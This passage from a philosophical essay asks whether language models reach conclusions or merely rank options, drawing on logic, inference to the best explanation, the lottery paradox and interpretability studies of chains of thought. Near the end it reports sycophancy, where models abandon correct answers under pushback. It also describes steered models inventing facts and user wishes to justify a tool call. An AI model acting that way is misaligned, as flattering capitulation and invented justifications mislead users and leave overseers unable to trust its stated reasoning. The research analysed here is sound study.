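The other type of argument has to show that the missing feature is necessary and that models lack it. Cognitive scientists still disagree about many such requirements, including whether consciousness needs a body.

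Failures on simple tasks are better evidence against reasoning, but they can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they read tokens instead of letters. They have also given the stock answer to an old riddle, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, after the riddle was changed so that the mother was dead. People make a similar mistake when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark and answer "two", overlooking that it was Noah's Ark. Errors like these suggest that a person or model made a hasty association in one case, but they do not show that it can only associate.

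Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that it can be reasonable to say a language model has beliefs, in the limited sense of internal representations that play the right role in its behaviour. They count rational deliberation and consciousness among the more demanding abilities. Someone who accepts the taking condition could therefore agree with most of their replies and still deny that language models reach conclusions.

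### Which objections concern ranking

Two systems help show whether an objection is about ranking. One is an imaginary language model that produces each token directly, without scoring alternatives, but otherwise has the same training and inner workings as a current model. The other is the Logic Theorist, which lists possible steps and applies explicit rules.

| Objection | Applies to a model that scores no options? | Applies to the Logic Theorist? |
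|---|---|---|
| It has no beliefs and does not take premises to support conclusions | Yes | Yes |
| It lacks sentence-like states and formal rules | Yes | No |
| Its only evidence is about words | Yes | No |
| It only associates | Yes | No |
| Nothing guarantees that its steps are logical | Yes | No |
| It decides by correlation | Yes | No |
| It gives an answer without settling the question | Yes, if it always has to answer | No, since it stops when it finds a proof |

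If these objections succeed against current language models, they succeed equally against a language model that ranks nothing. Only the first applies to the Logic Theorist, even though it is the system that lists options. That objection applies to any machine without beliefs, whatever procedure it uses.

The last objection comes closest to being about ranking. A program that always returns its top option treats a lead of one percentage point the same as a lead of 90. But a programmer could make the program withhold an answer unless the lead is large enough, and it would still be ranking options.

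## Whether picking the best option can be a way of concluding

Premise 3 has a strict reading and a mild one. On the strict reading, anyone who gets an answer by picking the highest-scoring option has not concluded it, whatever else they do. On the mild reading, picking the highest-scoring option is not enough by itself to count as concluding. Only the strict reading would rule out conclusions for every machine that ranks options, because on the mild reading the same machine might also do whatever else is needed.

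### Proof by listing every case

Logic textbooks teach a method that lists and scores options quite literally. Take this argument:

- If it is snowing, the school is closed.
- If the school is closed, Ana is at home.
- It is snowing.
- So Ana is at home.

Let p stand for "it is snowing", q for "the school is closed" and r for "Ana is at home". Each can be true or false, which makes eight cases. Logicians count "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. The last column of the table scores each case by how many of the three premises are true in it, counting p as the third.

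| p | q | r | If p then q | If q then r | Premises true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True | 3 |
| True | True | False | True | False | 2 |
| True | False | True | False | True | 2 |
| True | False | False | False | True | 2 |
| False | True | True | True | True | 2 |
| False | True | False | True | False | 1 |
| False | False | True | True | True | 2 |
| False | False | False | True | True | 2 |

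Only the top case scores 3, and r is true in that case, so Ana must be at home if the premises are true. Someone who fills in this table and comes to believe from it that Ana is at home has reached a conclusion by listing options, scoring them and picking the best. The strict reading of premise 3 is therefore false.

She could also have reasoned from p to q and then from q to r, which is much less work in a long argument. A table for 100 statements has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, while a chain of 100 statements takes 99 steps. But the result she gets from the table is still a conclusion, despite the extra work.

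The table also shows where the mild reading is right. Suppose nobody knows whether it is snowing. Four cases satisfy the two remaining "if" premises, and Ana is at home in three of them. A program that chose the majority answer would still say she is at home, but this no longer follows, because she is out in the fourth case. The full argument works because the table contains every case and the premises rule out every case in which Ana is out.

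### The solution of checkers

In *Checkers is solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues used a computer search to establish that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The project began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001 with faster computers.

One program worked backwards from the end of the game. It found the result of every position with one piece on the board, then with two, and so on up to ten, a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions with known results.

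Combining these results is reasoning. White has seven replies to one of Black's opening moves. One reply leads to a proven draw, and Black gets at least a draw after each of the other six. White can therefore force a draw but nothing better, so the opening move leads to a draw. The researchers did not need to know exactly how good the other six replies were. They also had to show that none of Black's other opening moves wins.

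The search also used scores. A checkers program estimated how good each position was, and a managing program used the estimates to choose what to examine next. At first, the managing program treated every position scoring above a threshold as a win and worked out a proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until only real wins counted. The estimates guided the search, but the finished proof does not depend on them.

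The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million. The rest could not affect the result, much as a chess program can ignore a reply that cannot change its decision. The search established that checkers is a draw, as grandmasters had suspected for decades.

The researchers reached their conclusion by relying on a procedure that listed positions and compared their values. This is true even if, as a defender of the argument could say, the programs themselves concluded nothing because they had no beliefs about checkers.

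### Accepting the best explanation

Outside mathematics and games, people can rarely list every case. They more often reason from evidence to whatever would best explain it. Someone who comes into the kitchen in the morning and finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack, because that explanation is less contrived than a burglar stopping to eat. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), which reports that most philosophers think people often reason this way in both science and everyday life.

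The philosopher Gilbert Harman defined this kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation, in 1965. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his account, in which a person starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other and infers that it is true. So the inference consists of comparing options and accepting the best one, as premises 1 and 2 describe.

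Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had just given birth. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the women who fell ill were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards, so he ruled out every explanation that applied equally to both. Medical students examined women only in that ward, and they often came straight from autopsies. Semmelweis inferred that the students were infecting the women. He had the students disinfect their hands, and the result supported his explanation.

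If the strict reading of premise 3 were correct, Semmelweis would not have reached a conclusion about childbed fever, because he compared several explanations and accepted the best one.

Lipton also thinks the theory is nearly empty if "best" means "most probable", because it then leaves out how scientists judge which explanation is most probable. He compares it to the observation that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. He therefore takes the best explanation to be the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true, for example because it covers more phenomena or describes a mechanism. Lipton's complaint also applies to the statement that an AI system picks the highest-scoring option, which leaves out how the system arrived at the scores.

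### The best of a poor set

Suppose a doctor gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The first is the best option, but it has a 70 percent chance of being wrong, so she has no good reason to believe it, even if she has to act on it.

The list may also be incomplete. If there is a 50% chance that the patient has some other disease, the four probabilities fall to 0.15, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.10, though their ranking stays the same. A program that applied a softmax to the four diagnoses would hide this problem, because its probabilities would add up to 1 even if all four were implausible.

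The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989, warning that the rule may lead people to believe "the best of a bad lot". Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, point out that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of. Even if the best possible explanation is usually true, people still need a reason to think it is on their list.

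One proposed fix is to add "none of the above" to the list, so that one of the options must be true. This works for probabilities if someone can estimate the chance that the list is incomplete. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to judge how well it explains anything.

Lipton's solution is to accept the best explanation only when it is also good enough, so a scientist may accept none of them. But nobody has a general test for "good enough". The philosopher Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion to the claim that the leading hypothesis is closer to the truth than its rivals. Similarly, a program that picks the best of fifty essays with a learned score can justifiably conclude, at most, that its pick is better than the others. A program that picks a proof because the proof checker Lean accepts it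 can justifiably conclude that the proof is valid.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would let people use the rule only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. That would be fairly late in an inquiry, when they already know a good deal. Others reject van Fraassen's objection altogether as fallacious or misguided, according to *Reactionary responses to the Bad Lot Objection*.

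Semmelweis's work fits the repaired versions of the rule better than the original. He used the difference between the wards to reject his early explanations, even the most plausible one, and to find a better one, which he then tested.

### The lottery paradox

Accepting the leading option whenever its probability is above some threshold might count as concluding. *The Lockean Thesis* (Silva 2024) explains a similar view of rational belief, on which it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it.

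Suppose the threshold for rational belief is a probability of 99 percent, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 99.9 percent, so it is rational to believe that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. Someone who puts these beliefs together must believe that every ticket will lose, but she knows that one will win.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, identifies three principles that cannot all be right. The first is the threshold principle. The second is that if it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe both together. The third is that it is never rational to believe a contradiction. Hardly anyone wants to give up the third, but Douven says philosophers are nowhere near agreeing on which of the other two to reject.

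Silva gives a reason to doubt the principle about combining beliefs. If 12 independent claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. So a person could reasonably accept each claim and doubt that all of them are true. But giving up the principle has a drawback, because people often reach conclusions so they can combine them in further reasoning.

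Other philosophers reject the threshold. In a chapter of the same book, Dana Nelkin argues that a high statistical probability alone never makes a belief rational. She compares her belief that her ticket will lose in a million-ticket lottery with her belief that she will be in Munich next month. The trip is more likely to fall through than the ticket is to win. But her plans and flight reservation are reasons to expect the trip, while her only evidence about the ticket is the proportion of tickets that lose.

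The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb holds that belief requires confidence that would stay high if the person learned something she now considers possible. The belief that her lottery ticket will lose fails this test, because learning that 998 of the other 999 tickets had lost would lower her confidence from 99.9 to 50 percent.

A language model that gives "No" a high probability when someone asks whether 391 is prime may have found the factors of 391. This is a problem for a sceptic about AI who uses Nelkin's position to argue that a model's probabilities never justify a conclusion. The argument would be persuasive if the model had only the frequency of past answers to go on.

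### What a ranking program would need

A program that always names the most probable disease is only ranking diseases. Suppose an engineer changes it so that it names a disease only if the probability is above 95 percent, after allowing for diseases not on its list. Until a disease passes that threshold, the program requests whichever test would best distinguish between the leading candidates. Once it names a disease, it stops testing, then works out the dose and checks for drug interactions on the assumption that the diagnosis is correct. It reconsiders the diagnosis only if the treatment fails.

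The new version still ranks diseases, but it also has a threshold for accepting an answer and a rule for when to stop looking, and it treats the answer as settled in later steps. It does much of what a doctor does when she goes from a working guess to a diagnosis. Someone who thinks a conclusion requires belief or understanding may still deny that the program reaches one, but the fact that it ranks diseases can't be their reason.

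The lottery paradox remains a problem for such a program. If it makes 1,000 diagnoses, each with a probability just over 95 percent, nearly 50 will probably be wrong, although it treated each as correct. People face this problem too. Silva describes someone with 1,000 clear memories of the past year, who has good reason to believe each memory and also good reason to think at least one is false.

### Producing the hypotheses

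A harder objection is that choosing among hypotheses is the easy part, and the real work is coming up with good ones. Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term "abduction" for explanatory reasoning of this sort. In a 1903 manuscript on the website FromThePage, he writes that a surprise creates the need for a new idea, and that abduction is the reasoning by which people set up a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* gives the pattern he proposed:

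- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt noticed a problem with this pattern in 1958. Since A already appears in the second line, the person must have thought of A before starting the inference. The pattern explains why she should take the idea seriously, but not how she thought of it.

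In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson revived Peirce's idea as an argument against AI. In his view, AI systems generalise from large amounts of data, whereas people make informed guesses, and nobody knows how to program that ability. He told TechTalks, in *Abductive inference*, that attempts to program it in the 1980s and 1990s had produced only variants of deduction.

The objection is strong against a program that can only rank a fixed list, because the right answer may not be on it. Semmelweis could have ranked overcrowding, diet and rough treatment as causes of childbed fever for years without suspecting the students' hands. The problem doesn't arise in chess or checkers, where the rules determine every legal move, but no rules determine every possible cause of a disease.

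But the objection does not show that selecting is different from concluding. A juror hears one explanation from the prosecution and another from the defence. She invented neither, but she can still conclude that the defendant is guilty. The Commens Encyclopedia, a reference work on Peirce, argues that selecting a hypothesis is inference but creating one is not. If that is right, a machine that could only select hypotheses would still be making inferences.

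Larson's description of AI is also out of date. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, 2026) divides abduction in language models into generating candidate explanations and selecting the most plausible one, and treats both as abilities that researchers can study. Language models readily generate explanations, and Larson was right only in the sense that nobody programmed them to do it, since they acquired the ability in training. How good their hypotheses are, and whether producing them counts as reasoning, are separate questions.

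### Whether language models only imitate explanation

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (December 2025), Luciano Floridi, Jessica Morley, Claudio Novelli and David Watson argue that producing such hypotheses is not reasoning. They think language models produce text that looks like abduction because they learned from text in which people explain things.

One example from Floridi and his colleagues is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened engine oil, then names the battery as the most likely cause. They think the model is only putting together probable sentences about cars, even though its answer looks like a mechanic's choice between two explanations. In their view, it singles out one cause at the end because people often finish explanations that way.

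They distinguish between discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, and justification, in which someone tests it. On their account, language models seem to manage discovery but cannot check their answers against the world. In one study they cite, assistants built on GPT models suggested how a crime might have happened. Investigators found some of the suggestions new and worth pursuing, even if they turned out to be wrong, but people had to check them.

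Floridi and colleagues also describe what they call "over-abduction". A person with too little information may decline to answer, while a model often offers an explanation anyway. This is the problem of the poor set in practice, and it is a reasonable criticism of any system that always returns its best guess. But developers can reduce the problem, and Floridi and colleagues recommend giving models a way to answer "I do not know".

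They reply to five objections:

- Some critics think that models do not infer at all, so comparing them with human reasoners is misleading. Floridi and colleagues answer that they are comparing only the form of the output, which resembles abduction for a systematic reason.
- Models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They answer that a model may have met similar problems in training, and may fail when someone changes the format.
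- Human explanation depends on knowing about causes. They reply that models learn many causal connections from language, such as the one between smoke and fire, and that these are often enough to imitate causal reasoning.
- Many outputs are too incoherent to resemble good explanations. They accept this for weaker models, but say that the resemblance improves as models do.
- The analysis may not apply to other kinds of language model. They say that they are discussing current token-based models, and that a reasoning model's hidden intermediate text is also made of predicted tokens.

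The reply about test results makes the position hard to test, because its defenders can say that a model that succeeds may have seen something similar, and still count a failure as proof that it cannot reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at how a model gets its answer. In Anthropic's experiment on state capitals, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended partly on an intermediate step identifying the state, not only on which words usually follow the question.

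Floridi and colleagues are also too strict about checking. They think that if a model needs other systems to test its answers, this only proves their point. But Semmelweis needed a hospital to test his explanation, and the inference was still his. A model that suggests why a program crashes, changes the code and runs it again has tested its hypothesis against something other than text. They could still say that the model does not understand the result, but that is a different objection from saying that it has no way to check.

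Their argument also doesn't support premise 1. They complain that the model only appears to compare the battery with the engine oil, not that comparing them is all it does.

### How people decide

Around 1940, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters considered better moves than strong amateurs did, but not many more of them, and they did not look much further ahead. The study supports Peirce and Larson's view that producing good options is important. It also shows that the best human players compare moves before they settle on one, even if they compare only a few.

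In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. They often considered only one option. Experienced commanders would recognise the kind of fire, think of a response and imagine carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they went ahead, and if not, they adjusted it or thought of another. They judged whether each plan was good enough, without comparing it with alternatives.

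Klein's work is good evidence that people can reach a decision without ranking options. But it relies on what the commanders remembered and could describe, and they may have rejected some alternatives without noticing. It is also not evidence that people who do compare options fail to reach a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some experimental evidence that, at least in some situations, people choosing between explanations accept the best one only if it is also good enough, but says there is otherwise little research on which rule people follow.

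Psychologists use mathematical models of evidence accumulation to explain quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left or right. In these models, a person collects small pieces of evidence for each answer and responds when the total for one answer crosses a threshold.

Suppose someone draws balls from a bag, putting each one back. The bag is equally likely to contain 60 percent red balls and 40 percent blue ones, or the reverse. Each red ball multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. If she says which colour is more common as soon as the odds either way pass 10 to 1, she needs to have drawn six more balls of one colour than the other, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. The table compares this with a lower threshold.

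| Lead needed | Average number of draws | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 balls | 8 | 77% |
| 6 balls | 25 | 92% |

People make a similar trade-off in experiments, taking longer and making fewer mistakes when researchers ask them to be careful. If the models of such decisions are right, people keep a score for each option until one score is high enough. This procedure has a threshold and a stopping rule, but it also ranks the options throughout.

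These models fit simple choices best, and they do not show that a mathematician or a judge works the same way. A sceptic could deny that seeing which way dots are moving is a conclusion, but it would be much harder to deny that a doctor who rules out three diseases and accepts a fourth has reached one, or that Semmelweis did. This evidence does not show that machines reach conclusions, since a machine may lack something else that people have. It does show that ranking options does not disqualify a machine unless it disqualifies people too. If it did disqualify people, a fire commander who carefully compared two ways into a building could not have reached a conclusion, while one who acted on the first plan that came to mind could have.

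## When a language model settles on an answer, and on what grounds

A doctor who has reached a diagnosis no longer treats the question as open. She based the diagnosis on her findings, so different findings would have led her to a different one, and she doesn't give it up just because a visitor asks if she is sure. Researchers have looked for each of these features in language models, mostly by altering a model's text or activations and checking whether its answer changes.

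### Cutting the chain of thought short

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it answers, and reading them does not reveal when the answer became fixed. To find that point, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain of thought short. They kept only the first sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and let the model complete the line. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, each time recording the answer and the model's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely first token.

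An invented chain of six sentences might give these results:

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 12 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.30 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.76 | +0.46 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.86 | +0.01 |

The third sentence is the commitment point, after which the final answer no longer changes. It brings the largest rise in confidence, 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues found that the median ratio was also 4.6 across 3,119 chains of thought that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b generated for a set of mathematics problems. So a single sentence usually takes the model from no firm answer to its final one.

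How early a language model settles on an answer depends mostly on the model. A version of Google's Gemma 4 often reached its commitment point after 13 to 23 percent of its text, depending on the test, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. In many of the later sentences, the model seemed to hesitate or recheck its work, but the answer it gave when forced to answer stayed the same.

Before the commitment point, the model often gave a different answer with high confidence and later dropped it. On the mathematics problems, chains with such a discarded answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. When gpt-oss-20b tried the same problem again, it tended to give and discard the same answers. This is fairly close to premise 1, since the model produces one option, drops it and produces another. But it goes through very few options, and the experiment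 does not show that it compares them side by side.

To test whether the answer depended on the earlier text, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, each by 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the commitment point | Changes after it |
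|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The difference is large, but the two conditions were not quite comparable. In the first, the researchers also removed everything after the commitment point, so the model could not correct the damage later. In the second, the model still had the whole first part undamaged. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs, so the later text can change an answer even if it normally just confirms it.

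### Easy questions and hard ones

Scalena and colleagues excluded every problem that the model solved without a chain of thought, and every problem where the chain raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. Because this removed the problems on which a model least needs to think, their results cannot show how often a model has its answer before it starts writing.

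Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, included easier questions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b two multiple-choice tests, one that mostly requires remembering facts and one with graduate-level science questions. At each stage, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: training a probe on its activations, forcing it to answer early, and having another language model read the text so far and report which answer the first model had reached.

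On the easy test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the reader could tell. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and then went through all four options three times, even though the probe had shown over 90 percent confidence in one option from the beginning. On the hard test, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

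That gradual improvement is compatible with the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found, because an average can rise smoothly even if every chain jumps. If ten chains each jump from no confidence to full confidence at a different tenth of their length, their average rises in nearly a straight line.

Expressions of doubt in the text were partly genuine. On the easy test, Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2 percent of steps in chains where the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent, and 4.5 percent in the others. On a question about the programming language Python, the model first followed the rules of an old version, then noticed that the question was about a newer one. Its answer changed in the text and in the probe's reading at about the same time. Across all the questions, however,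 neither the text nor the activations consistently changed first.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced early answers, mainly from the small model Qwen3-4B. Over all their questions, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the kind of task made an enormous difference:

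| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Average without brief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

In many of the changes, the answer switched for only a sentence or two and then switched back. The last column leaves these out. The paper's title describes tool choice very well, but not mathematics, where the forced answer changed at least once in four out of five problems.

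### Decisions before any reasoning text

A model can also decide whether to use a tool before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small reasoning models requests and descriptions of available tools, such as a weather service. They trained a probe on the activations just before the first word of the chain of thought. Given one case in which the model went on to use a tool and one in which it did not, the probe gave the first a higher score more than 90 percent of the time.

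Esakkiraja and colleagues then tried to change the decision using a method called steering. They took the average activations from cases where the model used a tool and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. Adding this difference to the activations in a new case pushes the model towards using a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They report that steering reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

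In one example, the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it had no way to play music. When steered, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the available tool set the volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Rationalisations like this were common. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered texts. On one test, their judgments agreed in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of these, both judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify using the tool.

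This is good evidence that a chain of thought can give the wrong grounds for a decision. It is weaker evidence that models normally decide first and justify the decision afterwards, because the steering continued while the model wrote and so acted on every sentence of the reasoning as well as on the original decision.

A model that decides early can still have reasons for its decision. The prompt lists the available tools, and the model processes the whole prompt before writing a word. The unsteered model was right that a volume control cannot play a song, and this may be simple enough to work out in a single forward pass. People also see at a glance that a key is too big for a lock, and put the reason into words only if someone asks.

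### Whether settling is only a stable ranking

All these experiments detect settling by checking which answer is currently on top. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, make this explicit. They asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it give its verdict on the last of five lines. At every token before the verdict, they computed

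δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P is the probability that the model would give that answer if it had to answer at that point. If δ is 0, the answers are level. If it is 2, "yes" has about 88 percent of the probability that the two share. Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed once its eventual answer leads by at least 2 and stays ahead until the verdict appears. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. It also happened with wrong answers, so a model that has settled is not necessarily right.

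One answer's lead over the other may not be what produces the model's verdict. The researchers chose the two answers and calculated the lead themselves. When Zhang and colleagues changed the model's activations, they could shift δ, but this did not reliably change the answer the model went on to write. A defender of the argument could still say that the findings support premises 1 and 2, because the model has a score for each answer, one answer takes the lead, and "settling" is just a name for a lead that lasts. That is a fair description of what the researchers measure.

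The objection also doesn't explain why the ranking of the answers changes and then stops changing. In the experiment by Scalena and colleagues, wrong numbers before the commitment point changed the answer far more often than wrong numbers after it. The ranking depends on the content of the earlier text and rarely changes after the commitment point. Psychologists similarly describe a person's decision as evidence building up until one answer is far enough ahead.

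Unlike people, language models often keep checking an answer after they have settled on it. If someone who has settled a question should stop inquiring into it, a model that rechecks its answer for another 760 tokens is behaving oddly. Either it has not treated the question as closed, or the rechecking is not really inquiry, because it so rarely affects the answer.

An external program can supply the missing stopping rule. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise from gpt-oss-20b's activations when its answer was final, and stopped the chain of thought there. On the mathematics problems, stopping at the probe's first signal kept 89 percent of the model's accuracy and used 39 percent fewer tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98 percent of the accuracy and used 26 percent fewer tokens. So the activations contain information about whether the answer is final, even though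 the model keeps writing.

### Answers that depend on the wrong details

A language model can settle on an answer for poor reasons. If its reasons are good, the answer should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does.

In one school problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Suppose we add that five of the eggs are brown. The answer is still $18, but a model that subtracts the brown eggs will get $8.

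Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) made this kind of test well known with *GSM-Symbolic*. When they added clauses that seemed relevant but weren't, accuracy fell by up to 65 percent. Showing a model several worked examples of the same question did not solve the problem. They concluded that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

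Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the problems also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under every alternative prompt they tried. They did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant clauses.

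The irrelevant clauses are therefore the better evidence against the models of 2024. The 65 percent figure says little about current models, which are far better at mathematics, but later research has shown how such a mistake can happen. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024 with 80 layers. They looked at the activations at the point where the model is about to give its answer, and found that it works through a problem in stages:

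- By layer 22, names and other details of the story have faded.
- By layer 36, the model has planned which operations to perform.
- At layer 40, the numbers from the problem appear.
- By layer 80, a probe can read the final answer.

An irrelevant clause disrupts the second stage, so the model plans an operation it should not perform, and the later stages carry it out. Qu and Gomes found attention heads that counteracted the wrong plan, and strengthening them corrected about half of the failures.

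In another experiment, they gave Llama a problem and a worked solution that left out a necessary step. The model was less ready to give its answer than when the same solution was paired with an equally long problem that didn't need that step. Copying one token's activations at layer 36 from the problem that didn't need the step removed 88 percent of this difference, while copying them at layer 30 removed only 8 percent. So the model is readier to finish when the solution does everything its plan requires, which is a good reason to finish.

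These results weaken the conclusion that Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from the failures. A pupil who believes that every number in a school problem must have a use will also subtract the brown eggs. Her reason is bad, but she still reaches her answer by working through the problem. The process Qu and Gomes found in Llama looks more like hers than like a search for the most similar problem in the training data.

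### A review of reasoning failures

Irrelevant clauses are one of many things that can make a model reason badly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many studies of such failures. It distinguishes failures that come from how models are built and trained, failures in particular fields, and failures that appear when someone makes a small change to a task the model otherwise does well.

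Several problems bear on whether a model's answers depend on reasons. A model may answer differently when someone reorders the same information or rephrases a question without changing its logic. It may also give too much weight to whatever comes first. Models such as o1-mini pass many standard tests of whether they can tell what another person believes, but can still fail after simple changes to the tests. Song and colleagues trace some of these problems to human errors in the training text and to the human raters who help train the models.

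In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the review confirms that reasoning remains a core problem for language models and that companies should look for alternatives. The review shows that the failures are varied and hard to remove, but not how common they are, because it was designed to collect them. The models it names also include GPT-4 and o1-mini, which were no longer the strongest when it was published.

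Song and colleagues also say that their review is not meant to decide whether models reason as people do. Psychologists first described some of these errors in people, who also change their answers when a question is reworded. Marcus can reasonably call a system with so many weaknesses unreliable. To show that it never reaches conclusions, he would need a failure that people don't share, or one so general that no part of the model's answers depended on the relevant facts. The experiments on word problems are evidence against such a general failure.

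### Holding an answer under pushback

The evidence is least favourable to language models on whether they keep their answers. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which Claude 4.5 correctly identifies Mars as the Red Planet. When the user replies that most people disagree and asks if it is sure, the model changes its answer to Venus, although the reply gives no new information about either planet.

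Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, depending on the model. When the user firmly stated something false, 15 to 34 percent of answers changed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to the user in 18 percent of trials.

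If a model changes its answer when someone asks if it is sure, that is a good reason to doubt that it had fully concluded anything. But it doesn't support the claim that the model only ranks options, because a chess program also ranks options and wouldn't change its move in response to that question.

Changing an answer can also be right. A doctor should reconsider her diagnosis if a colleague shows her a new test result, but not if he only looks doubtful. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models partly do change their answers for good reasons. When users challenged answers casually, models gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones, and the fuller arguments that persuaded models were, on average, better reasoned than the models' own. But casual, confident disagreement also persuaded models 84.5 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer in 93.9 percent of cases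 when asked "Are you sure?", far above the 4 to 11 percent in the other study, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the test.

A wrong answer can sway a language model more when it comes with a bad argument than when it is merely suggested. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave newer models a wrong answer to each exercise in three ways. One included a mistaken justification written by another model, which lowered performance by 34 percent, compared with 11 and 7 percent for the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models when given no suggestion but were very vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted them best. A person might also fall for a plausible argument, and a model that does is at least responding to something that looks like a reason.

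On short factual questions, a model's response to pushback looks less like reconsideration. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that when a user disagreed and named another answer, almost all of the effect came from naming the answer. Challenges that didn't name one made some correct answers wrong, but neither challenging a wrong answer nor asking the question again led the model to the right one. If challenges made the model reconsider, they should have corrected some mistakes as well as causing them.

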